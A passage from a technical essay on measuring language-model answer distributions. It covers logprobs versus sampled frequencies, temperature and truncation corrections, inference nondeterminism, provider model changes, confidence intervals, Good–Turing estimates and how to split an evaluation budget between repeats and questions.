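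Psychologists who use models to rate words must also choose what to compare the token probabilities with. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) recommend weighting the possible ratings by their token probabilities where a service reports them. They insist on checking the results against human ratings. This is sensible when the aim is to replace human raters, but it doesn't examine how often the model itself gives each rating.

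Two studies measure distributions of answers more carefully, but neither compares token probabilities with how often a model gives each answer across separate calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses 200 separate calls per condition at a temperature of 1, mainly with GPT-4o but also with other models, including the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. It compares the answer frequencies with the distribution the prompt asked for or with real survey results. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) compares token probabilities with a list of numbers from a single reply.

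Direct tests therefore seem to be scarce, particularly on individual questions with open-weight models. An evaluator could easily run one by downloading a model, choosing questions with one-token answers, and, for each question, recording the full distribution and drawing several hundred replies at the same temperature. The comparison should allow for chance. With the probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099 from the earlier example, even a model that followed its probabilities perfectly would need about 3.4% of 200 replies changed, on average, to match the prediction exactly. Only a gap too large to be explained by chance would count against the prediction.

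Few researchers have published such a test, perhaps because they expect the probabilities and frequencies to agree. When they run a model on their own computer, they can inspect the program that draws each token from the probabilities, so a mismatch would most likely be due to a programming error. The outcome is less predictable on a hosted service, where users cannot inspect that program.

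## Does a hosted model sample from the distribution it reports?

A hosted service takes a prompt and settings and returns text, sometimes with logprobs. The server computes both from the same logits, but it can adjust the probabilities after recording the logprobs and before drawing a token. If it does, the text is sampled from a different distribution than the one the logprobs describe.

Suppose a service reports a probability of 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B, and no other token is possible. If the service draws from exactly that distribution, about 90% of replies will be A. Other settings give other frequencies, even though the reported probabilities may stay the same:

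| Setting used for the draw | Expected frequency of A | Expected frequency of B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, bias of +1 on B | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Top-p sampling at 0.9 removes B because A's probability alone reaches the threshold. If A had a probability of 0.899, the service would keep B as well, and B would appear in about 10% of replies instead of none.

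The last row uses a setting that OpenAI calls logit bias, which adds a number chosen by the user to a token's logit before sampling. Adding 1 to B's logit multiplies the odds of B by *e*, about 2.7. OpenAI also offers frequency and presence penalties, which make a token less likely if it has already appeared in the text.

### Correcting for temperature

An evaluator who has logprobs for a temperature of 1 can calculate the probabilities at another temperature without knowing the logits. If $p_i$ is the reported probability of token *i*, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

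$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

This works because $p_i$ is $e^{z_i}$ divided by a number that is the same for every token. Raising $p_i$ to the power $1/\tau$ turns the numerator into $e^{z_i/\tau}$, and the shared number cancels when we divide each result by their sum. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.81 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives 0.988 and 0.012.

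The formula requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but services list only the most likely ones. The omission hardly matters at low temperatures but can matter at high ones. Suppose A has a probability of 0.899, B has 0.100, and the remaining 0.001 is spread evenly over 1,000 unlisted tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the unlisted tokens together would come up about once in a billion draws. At a temperature of 2, they would come up in 44% of draws, and A's share would fall to 42%. An evaluator who applied the formula to A and B alone would get the ratio between them right (3 to 1) but would expect A in 75% of draws.

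When several tokens express one answer, the evaluator has to correct each token's probability for temperature before adding them up. If "A" and "a" each have probability 0.45 and "B" has 0.10, the two spellings of A together come to 0.976 at a temperature of 0.5. Adding first and correcting afterwards would give 0.988. For a reply of several tokens, the evaluator has to make the correction at every position, because the denominator depends on the text so far.

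Truncation complicates the calculation because the result depends on whether the service truncates before or after applying the temperature. If it applies a temperature of 2 and then a top-p of 0.9, A has a probability of only 0.75 when truncation begins, so B is kept and makes up a quarter of replies. If the service truncates first, it removes B before the temperature can raise B's share.

### What the reported logprobs refer to

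All of this assumes that the reported logprobs are for a temperature of 1, which seems to be the usual practice. vLLM, an open-source program that many providers use to run models, by default computes logprobs from the model's raw output, before applying temperature or penalties. Whoever runs the server can switch to a "processed" mode, whose logprobs reflect temperature, top-p and top-k. Two services running the same model on vLLM could therefore report different logprobs for the same prompt and settings.

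OpenAI's reference page does not state the temperature for its logprobs. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025) write that vLLM and the OpenAI API typically calculate logprobs at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature they use to choose the token. This suits their purpose because they want a measure of the model's uncertainty that does not change with the user's settings. But an evaluator who uses these logprobs to predict frequencies has to correct them when the sampling temperature is not 1.

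An evaluator can test whether a particular service accounts for temperature in its reported logprobs by sending one prompt several times at a temperature of 0.5 and several times at 2, then comparing the reported probabilities of the first token. In the example above, they would stay near 0.90 if the service ignores temperature, and would be 0.988 at 0.5 and 0.75 at 2 if it accounts for temperature.

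Reported probabilities of exactly zero also suggest that a filter removed some tokens before the server made its list, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero. In *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a question on vLLM's forum, a user printed a list of 20 tokens, 17 of which had a probability of exactly 0.0.

Truncation is harder to detect when the service applies it by default. Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI have a default top-p of 0.95, so an answer with a probability of 4% would never appear if another answer had 96%. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* argues that OpenAI fixed top-p at 0.98 for some GPT-5 models, because requests with any other value used to fail. If so, those models would never return a score with a probability of 0.32%, like the 2 in Thelwall and Yang's example.

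A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, goes further and claims, without giving evidence, that OpenAI computes logprobs with a separate softmax that hides special tokens and masks the probability of any sampled token outside the top 20. If this is true, it would matter little for an answer with a probability of 0.9, but it would make the logprobs unreliable for rare answers.

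### Which models return logprobs in late 2026

Evaluators can often learn less about the newest models than about older ones. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, users of the GPT-6 family can set temperature and top-p or request logprobs only if they set the reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI notes in its advice on the older GPT-5.6 models that they have it too.

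Even a model that accepts the request may not return the full list of up to 20 alternatives. In the thread on GPT-5.2, one user tested four models. All four returned the logprob of the token they had drawn, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 returned server errors when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and does not list logprobs among the baseline settings. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, which covers an earlier version on Amazon's cloud service, requires temperature to be unset or 1.0, and top-p to be unset or at least 0.99 and below 1. To estimate how often these models give each answer, evaluators can only count replies generated at the provider's own settings.

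Some intermediaries ignore a setting without returning an error. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. An evaluator who requested a temperature of 0.5 from such a model would get replies at the provider's setting instead. If that setting was 1, an answer expected in 98.8% of replies would appear in 90%, and the evaluator might attribute the difference to an error in the prediction.

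Google's support for logprobs is less clear. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives per token on Vertex AI. But J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that neither model returned any, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. According to an error message quoted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support logprobs. The user who quoted it says the same code had worked until that day, and another user reports losing access on Gemini 2.5 as well. A study that depends on logprobs can therefore become impossible to repeat even if the model is still available.

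In the widest survey, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of these, 710 replied, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs on request. Azure and Fireworks returned 5 logprobs per position, xAI returned 8, and the others returned 20. The 164 included all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models, which anyone can download.

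Downloading a model is still the most reliable way to see its probabilities. vLLM returns at most 20 logprobs per position by default, but the person running it can raise the limit to cover the whole vocabulary.

### What a short list leaves out

A list of 20 tokens omits nearly all of a model's vocabulary, but in most positions the omitted tokens have very little probability. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, and in the median case the tokens outside the top 10 had a combined probability below 0.0001. That median is for ordinary running text, where the next token is often almost certain. The first token of an answer to a contested question could have a much flatter distribution.

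An absent token's probability also cannot exceed that of the last token on the list, or the total probability that the list leaves unaccounted for. Thelwall and Yang gave the missing score of 1* a probability of zero, which was harmless because the true figure could not have been above 0.00005, the probability of a token that did make the list. But a service that returns five tokens always omits at least two points of a seven-point scale, and if the distribution is fairly flat, each omitted point could have a probability of 10% or more.

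The missing tokens also affect rescaled probabilities. Suppose a list of five contains A with 0.50, B with 0.20, C with 0.10, "The" with 0.08 and "I" with 0.04. The remaining 0.08 belongs to unlisted tokens. Rescaling the three options gives A 0.625, which is its correct share of the replies that begin with A, B or C. Using 0.625 as an estimate for all replies means assuming that those beginning with any other token will divide between A, B and C in the same proportions.

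Without that assumption, the list gives only a range for each answer's probability. Replies that begin with "The", "I" or an unlisted token have a total probability of 0.20. If none of them mean A, the probability of A is 0.50, and if all of them do, it is 0.70. Likewise, the probability of B is between 0.20 and 0.40. When the range is this wide, an evaluator can rewrite the prompt so that fewer replies begin with other words, or sample replies and count the answers instead. If the range is 0.899 to 0.901, the rescaled estimate is off by at most 0.002.

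### Why identical requests produce different logits

Even when an evaluator knows all the settings, the reported probabilities can change from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the logprobs for the first token of the reply. The logprob of each token fluctuated around an average. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the service calculates the logits before it samples a token.

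Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round when they add. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The result then depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from an AI company, adds eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

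A model calculates each logit by adding up very long lists of numbers, and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different logit. Thinking Machines argue that unpredictable timing among the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU), a common explanation for why the order varies, is not the cause when a model generates text. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would also repeat its results.

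Servers process many users' requests in one batch to save time, and the size of the batch varies. When the batch is large, each core can do a complete sum for one request. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the program splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. A user's logits therefore depend on how busy the server is, but not on the content of other people's requests.

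Routing adds another source of variation. A large service runs copies of a model on many machines, and Chauvin and colleagues note that successive requests are likely to go to different GPUs. Different types of GPU and versions of the software may add numbers in a different order.

Thinking Machines showed the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. They set the temperature to 0, so the program always took the most likely token, and sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When they replaced the relevant parts of the program with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 replies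 were identical.

At a temperature of 0, if answers A and B are almost tied, a shift of just 0.001 in the logits can determine which one the model gives. At a temperature of 1, the same shift would move the probability of A only from 0.50000 to 0.50025. An evaluator who uses a temperature of 0 to get a single stable answer may therefore see two different answers to the same question when the top two are nearly tied. The risk is much smaller for a one-token answer with a clear favourite.

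Rounding may not account for all the variation on commercial services. ChatGPT reported both 82% and 92% for one journal article. That difference corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 in the gap between two logits, hundreds of times larger than the shift in the example above. Different hardware or software could have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

Fixing the order of additions also slows the model down. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard program and 42 seconds with the faster of two consistent versions. People who run their own models can choose to accept the delay, but users of hosted services are limited to what the provider offers. OpenAI has deprecated two tools that were meant to help, a seed that made repeated requests more likely to return the same result and a "fingerprint" that identified the server's configuration.

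### One reading or the average?

If the probability of A changes from query to query, the long-run frequency of A is the average of those probabilities, as it is when an evaluator mixes two versions of a prompt. A server that is equally likely to give A a probability of 0.82 or 0.92 will return it in 87% of replies, so either reading alone would mislead. In general, if $P$ is the probability that applies to a randomly chosen query,

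$$\Pr(\text{A}) = \mathbb{E}[P]$$

Averaging several readings therefore gives a better estimate than relying on one, as long as the evaluator averages probabilities and not logprobs. If the probability of a rare answer alternates between 0.01 and 0.09, its frequency will be 0.05. Averaging the two logprobs and converting the result back to a probability gives 0.03. Chauvin and colleagues average logprobs, but the bias does not matter for their purpose, which is to detect changes.

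The temperature correction should also come before averaging. For example, if the readings for A are 0.5 and 0.9, B is the only alternative, and the temperature is 0.5, correcting each reading first gives 0.5 and 0.988, which average 0.744. Averaging first gives 0.7, which the formula corrects to 0.845.

If the load on a server changes slowly, five readings taken within a minute may come from similar batches and so agree more closely than readings taken on different days. Spreading the readings over the same period as the repeated queries gives a better estimate of the average probability across those queries.

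### When the provider changes the model

Fluctuation around a stable average is manageable, but the average can change if a provider replaces the model or changes how it runs. Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months, sending "x" every hour and recording the logprobs of the first token. For each endpoint, they compared the average logprobs over 24 readings with the averages over the next 24. They flagged a change if the tokens' averages moved by more than 1.0 overall (a factor of 2.7 in probability) and the movement was at least 12 standard deviations above what was normal for that endpoint.

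By this strict standard they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at a constant rate, a one-month study of one endpoint would have about a 7% chance of including a change. For Fireworks, which had the highest rate, 2.2 a year, the chance would be about 17%. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but the combined 6.9 years of tracking doesn't rule out a rate of around 0.4 a year.

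Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. The other three were on Azure and xAI endpoints. OpenAI, Azure and xAI together had about 0.3 changes per year of tracking, compared with 1.1 for the other seven providers. Three changes are too few for a precise comparison, but the 34 changes to open-weight models show that publishing a model's weights does not keep a hosted copy stable. A provider can still switch to a compressed version, update its software or change the instructions it adds to each prompt.

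Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four of the providers about earlier suspected cases, and none confirmed a specific change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 may have been trivial. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a minor edit to the program that converts tokens into text.

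The threshold would have missed smaller changes, although logprobs can reveal them. In laboratory tests, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small open-weight models in 58 ways each, for example by training them on a few extra conversations or deleting some of their weights. They took ten readings from the original and ten from the altered version. Given one altered and one unaltered model, their method gave the altered one the higher score about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for a method that compares the generated text. Hourly monitoring with logprobs would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so an evaluator could run it alongside a longer study. However, a shift that is detectable in logprobs can be far too small to affect a count of 100 replies, so an alarm would not show that the answers to the study's own questions had changed.

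An old logprob is not a fair comparison for new replies if the model has changed substantially in between. Suppose an evaluator reads a probability of 0.90 for A and then sends 100 queries over several weeks. Halfway through the queries, the provider updates the model, and the probability falls to 0.60. About 75 of the 100 replies will be A. The replies were sampled from the model's token probabilities both before and after the update, but an evaluator who compares 75% with the original 0.90 could conclude that they weren't.

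Requesting logprobs with every repeated query avoids this mistake. The expected number of As is then the sum of the probabilities reported for A across all queries, after any correction for temperature and truncation. In this example, 50 queries at 0.90 and 50 at 0.60 give an expected total of 75, with a standard deviation of about 4. A count of 73 would fit the reported probabilities well, but a count of 90 would be strong evidence that the service was sampling from a different distribution.

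## How many repeated queries are enough?

An evaluator who cannot read the token probabilities, or does not trust them, has to count replies. The number needed depends mainly on how large an error the evaluator can tolerate.

As before, score each reply 1 if it is A and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the answer probability of A. Squaring a 1 or a 0 changes nothing, so the average squared score is also *p*, and the variance of one score is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent replies add up, so the total over *n* replies has a variance of $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by *n* to get a share divides its variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and *p*:

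$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Queries | Standard error when p = 0.9 | Standard error when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.4 points | 22.4 points |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |

In large samples, the observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. For a margin of three percentage points either way, the evaluator needs $p(1-p)(1.96/0.03)^2$ queries, which is 385 when *p* is 0.9 and 1,068 when it is 0.5. An evaluator who has no estimate of *p* can plan for 0.5, the value that requires the most queries. A margin of one point requires nine times as many queries.

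Estimating the probability of every possible token takes far more samples. *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) studied text generators that produced words or characters, some without probabilities. The paper calculated that more than eight million samples would guarantee, with 99% confidence, an error below 0.1 percentage points for every word in a vocabulary of 50,000.

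The paper used 2,000 samples for its own models, which chose among 27 characters, because by then ten more samples changed the estimates by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is a weak check, because ten new samples will usually move a share based on 2,000 by less than 0.1 points even if the share is wrong by a full point. The sample was still adequate for the paper's purpose, which was to estimate an average over a whole text. For one model that reported its probabilities, the sampled estimate was 1.95 bits per character and the true value was 1.85.

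### Small samples and lopsided answers

Because *p* is unknown, evaluators usually put the observed share into the formula instead. If all five replies are A, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model might still give other answers. If 19 of 20 are A, the 95% interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

If a model answers A with probability 0.9, about 12% of batches of 20 replies will be all As. Mostly because of these batches, the usual interval contains the true rate only 88% of the time.

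The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate. It contains every *p* that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share. Five As in five replies give an interval from 57% to 100%, and 19 in 20 give 76% to 99%. In the example with a true rate of 0.9, the interval contains that rate in about 96% of batches.

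An exact interval uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. For five As in five replies, the interval runs from 48% to 100%. It is wider than Wilson's because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. For 66 As in 100 replies, the choice of formula makes little difference, as the usual one gives 56.7% to 75.3% and Wilson's gives 56.3% to 74.5%.

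In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn of a similar problem with benchmark scores. Error bars based on the normal approximation are usually far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred data points.

Liu and colleagues also used small samples, estimating GPT-4's hidden token probabilities from 20 replies. They set both temperature and top-p to 1, so neither setting altered the model's distribution. Twenty replies can only give shares in steps of five percentage points, and a score with a probability of 5% won't appear in any of them about 36% of the time.

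The average score is easier to estimate than the individual probabilities. If a model scores a summary 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, the average of 20 scores has a standard error of 0.11. Even so, on a benchmark of news summaries, weighting GPT-4's scores by their estimated probabilities raised their rank correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514.

### Answers that never appear

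If an answer has a probability of *p*, the chance that none of *n* queries returns it is $(1-p)^n$. If *p* is 1%, this chance is 37% for 100 queries, and an evaluator needs 299 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once.

The same formula shows what a count of zero can rule out. Setting $(1-p)^{100}$ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of 2.95%, so an answer that never appears in 100 replies could still have a rate of about 3% at 95% confidence. In general the limit is close to 3/*n*. (This is a one-sided limit; the exact two-sided interval from the previous section extends to 3.6%.)

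Counting repeated replies is impractical for much rarer answers. In Thelwall and Yang's example, the logprobs from a single query gave a 4* score for one article a probability of 0.00005, or about one reply in 20,000. With 20,000 queries, there would still be a 37% chance of never seeing that score, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 60,000.

These calculations concern an answer the evaluator named in advance. An open question may also have answers that nobody thought of. Suppose a model names a fruit in each of 20 replies: apple nine times, banana six times, mango twice, and cherry, fig and plum once each. How likely is the next reply to name a fruit that is not on this list?

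The Good–Turing estimate is the number of answers seen exactly once divided by the number of replies, here 3/20, or 15%. It uses answers seen once because each would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19 replies. In this sample, those answers are cherry, fig and plum. Every other reply names a fruit that appears at least twice, so removing that reply would still leave the fruit in the sample.

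*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, states the exact relationship. If $K_1(n+1)$ is the number of answers that appear exactly once in $n+1$ independent replies, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K_1(n+1)]}{n+1} = \sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n$$

The answer *y* appears exactly once in $n+1$ replies with probability $(n+1)\,p_y(1-p_y)^n$, since it can be in any of the $n+1$ positions. Dividing by $n+1$ gives the probability that the first *n* replies don't include *y* and the next one does. Summing this over all answers gives the expected probability that the next reply is an answer not seen in the first *n*. Strictly, then, the 15% applies after 19 replies rather than 20, but the difference is usually small.

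The idea came from Alan Turing's work on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The method works best for rare and unseen answers. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the observed share is more accurate for common answers, so 9/20 is still the better estimate of the rate of "apple".

The estimate can be zero even when the queries have missed an answer. If 100 queries miss an answer with a probability of 1% and every other answer appears several times, the estimate will be zero although the true figure is at least 1%. The evaluator also has to group replies by meaning before calculating the estimate. Otherwise "plum" and "a plum" could count as two answers seen once each and inflate it.

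*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of the method to estimate how many items of knowledge, such as theorems, a model has not yet produced. This number can be large even when the combined probability of the unseen items is small. For example, a model might be able to produce a thousand more theorems, even though only one reply in a hundred would contain any of them.

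### Rare behaviour across many prompts

A safety evaluator may want to know how often a model does something harmful across all the prompts users might send. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton study a problem of this kind, estimating the probability that a particular token is the model's most likely next token on a randomly drawn prompt.

Repeating a single query would reveal nothing here, because each prompt has only one top token. Reading the logits for one prompt would not help either. If one prompt in a million triggers the behaviour, the evaluator has to find that prompt or infer that it exists.

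Wu and Hilton tested small models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text. They used more than four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls, so ordinary sampling would almost always miss the target token.

Importance sampling, the more accurate of the two approaches, draws prompts that are more likely to trigger the behaviour and then corrects for that choice by weighting the results. If a prompt has a probability of one in a million in ordinary use but one in 100 in the altered sample, each time it triggers the behaviour counts as 1/10,000 of a success. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour's rate in ordinary use.

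This approach works only if the search finds some triggering prompts. The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need any. It fits a distribution to the model's internal values or logits on ordinary prompts and extrapolates to the extreme values that would produce the target token. One version splits each internal state into two parts, which are assumed to be independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so *n* real samples yield $n^2$ artificial ones. Its accuracy depends on that assumption. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling.

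### More repeats or more questions?

Most benchmarks report an average over many questions, which gives the evaluator two ways to spend a budget. Suppose a test has *n* questions and the model answers each one *K* times. Write $x_i$ for the model's long-run score on question *i* and $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of its individual answers around that score. By the law of total variance, the average score has a variance of

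$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and repeats do not reduce it. More questions reduce both terms. With a fixed total of $B = nK$ queries, the variance is $(K\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2])/B$, which grows with *K*. If new questions are freely available, the evaluator should therefore ask each question once.

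This reasoning treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. An evaluator who cares only about the questions on the list can drop the first term, and then only the total number of queries matters. Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, has $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2] = 1/6$. With 1,000 queries, it gives these standard errors:

| Division of the budget | Average over all similar questions | Average over the listed questions |
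|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 200 questions, 5 times each | 2.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 questions, 10 times each | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |

On real benchmarks, repeats can help even less than in Miller's example. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

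Treating all 495 attempts per model as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. For the 99 listed problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted stable differences in difficulty between problems as random noise. These results are for a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably remove more noise at a higher temperature.

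*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that averaging repeated answers often helps a great deal when two models are compared on the same questions. If the same questions are hard for both models, subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the variation in difficulty, and randomness in the answers becomes the larger part of what remains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models must be at least about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis uses one answer per question and ignores that both models answered the same questions. If the analysis pairs the two models' scores on each question and averages repeated answers, two to four points are enough.

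In Miller's planning example, also a paired comparison, going from one answer per question to ten on 198 questions lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5 because of an earlier arithmetic slip.)

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise. In the evenly spread example, a single answer at a temperature of 1 has a total variance of 1/4, with 1/12 from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the answers. At a temperature of 0, the model's answer to each two-option question is either always right or always wrong. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeated queries can't reduce it. Wang measured the same shift on the coding benchmark CRUXEval. Random answers caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8, and differences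 between questions caused most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed similar.

Repeats also make more sense when questions are expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of repeats as

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a question}}{\text{cost of an answer}}}$$

On the paper's benchmark, repeats become worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of getting one answer, and five repeats are best when it takes about 88 times the resources. The paper recommends a pilot with two or three repeats, mainly to measure the two variances.

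Indeed's engineers suggest starting with three or five repeats. They show that *K* repeats multiply the width of the interval by $\sqrt{(1+(K-1)\rho)/K}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two scores on the same question. In their simulation the correlation is 0.025, so five repeats cut the width by more than half. At the median correlation of 0.744 that Zhou and colleagues measured, five repeats would cut it by only 11%.

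The evaluator should average the scores across repeats instead of scoring only the most common answer to each question. If a model is right 70% of the time on every question, a majority vote over three answers is right 78% of the time. The higher figure is the accuracy of a system that always asks three times and takes the majority answer.

Repeating every question equally often can also waste queries. To get the same standard error, a question whose answers split evenly needs about 25 times as many replies as one that gets the same answer 99% of the time. For this reason, the method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) sends more queries about the texts whose scores vary most. The method in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeats. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration,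 its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%.

Extra queries can also be used to ask a question in different phrasings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. Asking every question three times in the same words gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that first added questions and then, once these ran out, added new phrasings. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four phrasings, and adding questions or repeats cannot remove the error from using only one phrasing.

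When another model grades the answers, the choice of grader can matter more than the number of repeats. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while random variation between repeats accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three phrasings and three graders cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five phrasings and eight repeats with the same graders cut it by another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

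### The Dice Roll reliability figures

Żatuchin, whose company uses the Dice Roll protocol in a commercial product, reports a reliability of 0.96 for five repeated queries. It would be easy to conclude that five queries are enough, but this figure measures how well the average answers distinguish one question from another:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}/n}$$

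Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between combinations of question and model, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated replies to the same question.

The paper's first version gave lower reliabilities of 0.58 for five queries, 0.74 for ten and 0.81 for 15, and based fixed recommendations on them. In a correction, Żatuchin explains that these numbers match the output of a synthetic data generator, which the analysis notebook had used in place of the study's data. The second version withdraws the recommendations and recalculates the figures from real replies.

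The 0.96 comes from the study of 250 brand questions. For the five versions of one gift question, the reliability of five queries is 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The variance among replies to the same question was similar in both studies (0.080 and 0.082 on the paper's logarithmic scale), but the variance between questions was 0.414 for the brand questions and 0.006 for the gift questions. Five queries therefore measure each question's average with about the same precision in both studies, which is enough to distinguish very different questions well but not near-identical ones.

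The corrected paper recommends running a pilot to estimate both variances, then using $4\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ queries per question for a reliability of 0.80. The formula gives one query per question for the 250 questions and 56 for the gift question, although the data for the gift question are compatible with any number from 19 upwards.

In Żatuchin's simulations of brand counts from one model, 15 to 25 replies to each of two prompts gave an 80% chance of detecting a large difference between them. With five replies to each, the chance was between 15% and 23%, depending on the test and the simulated counts. Even when reliability is high, an estimate of how often a model gives one particular answer has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points with five queries.

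## What if the answer follows other words or takes several tokens?

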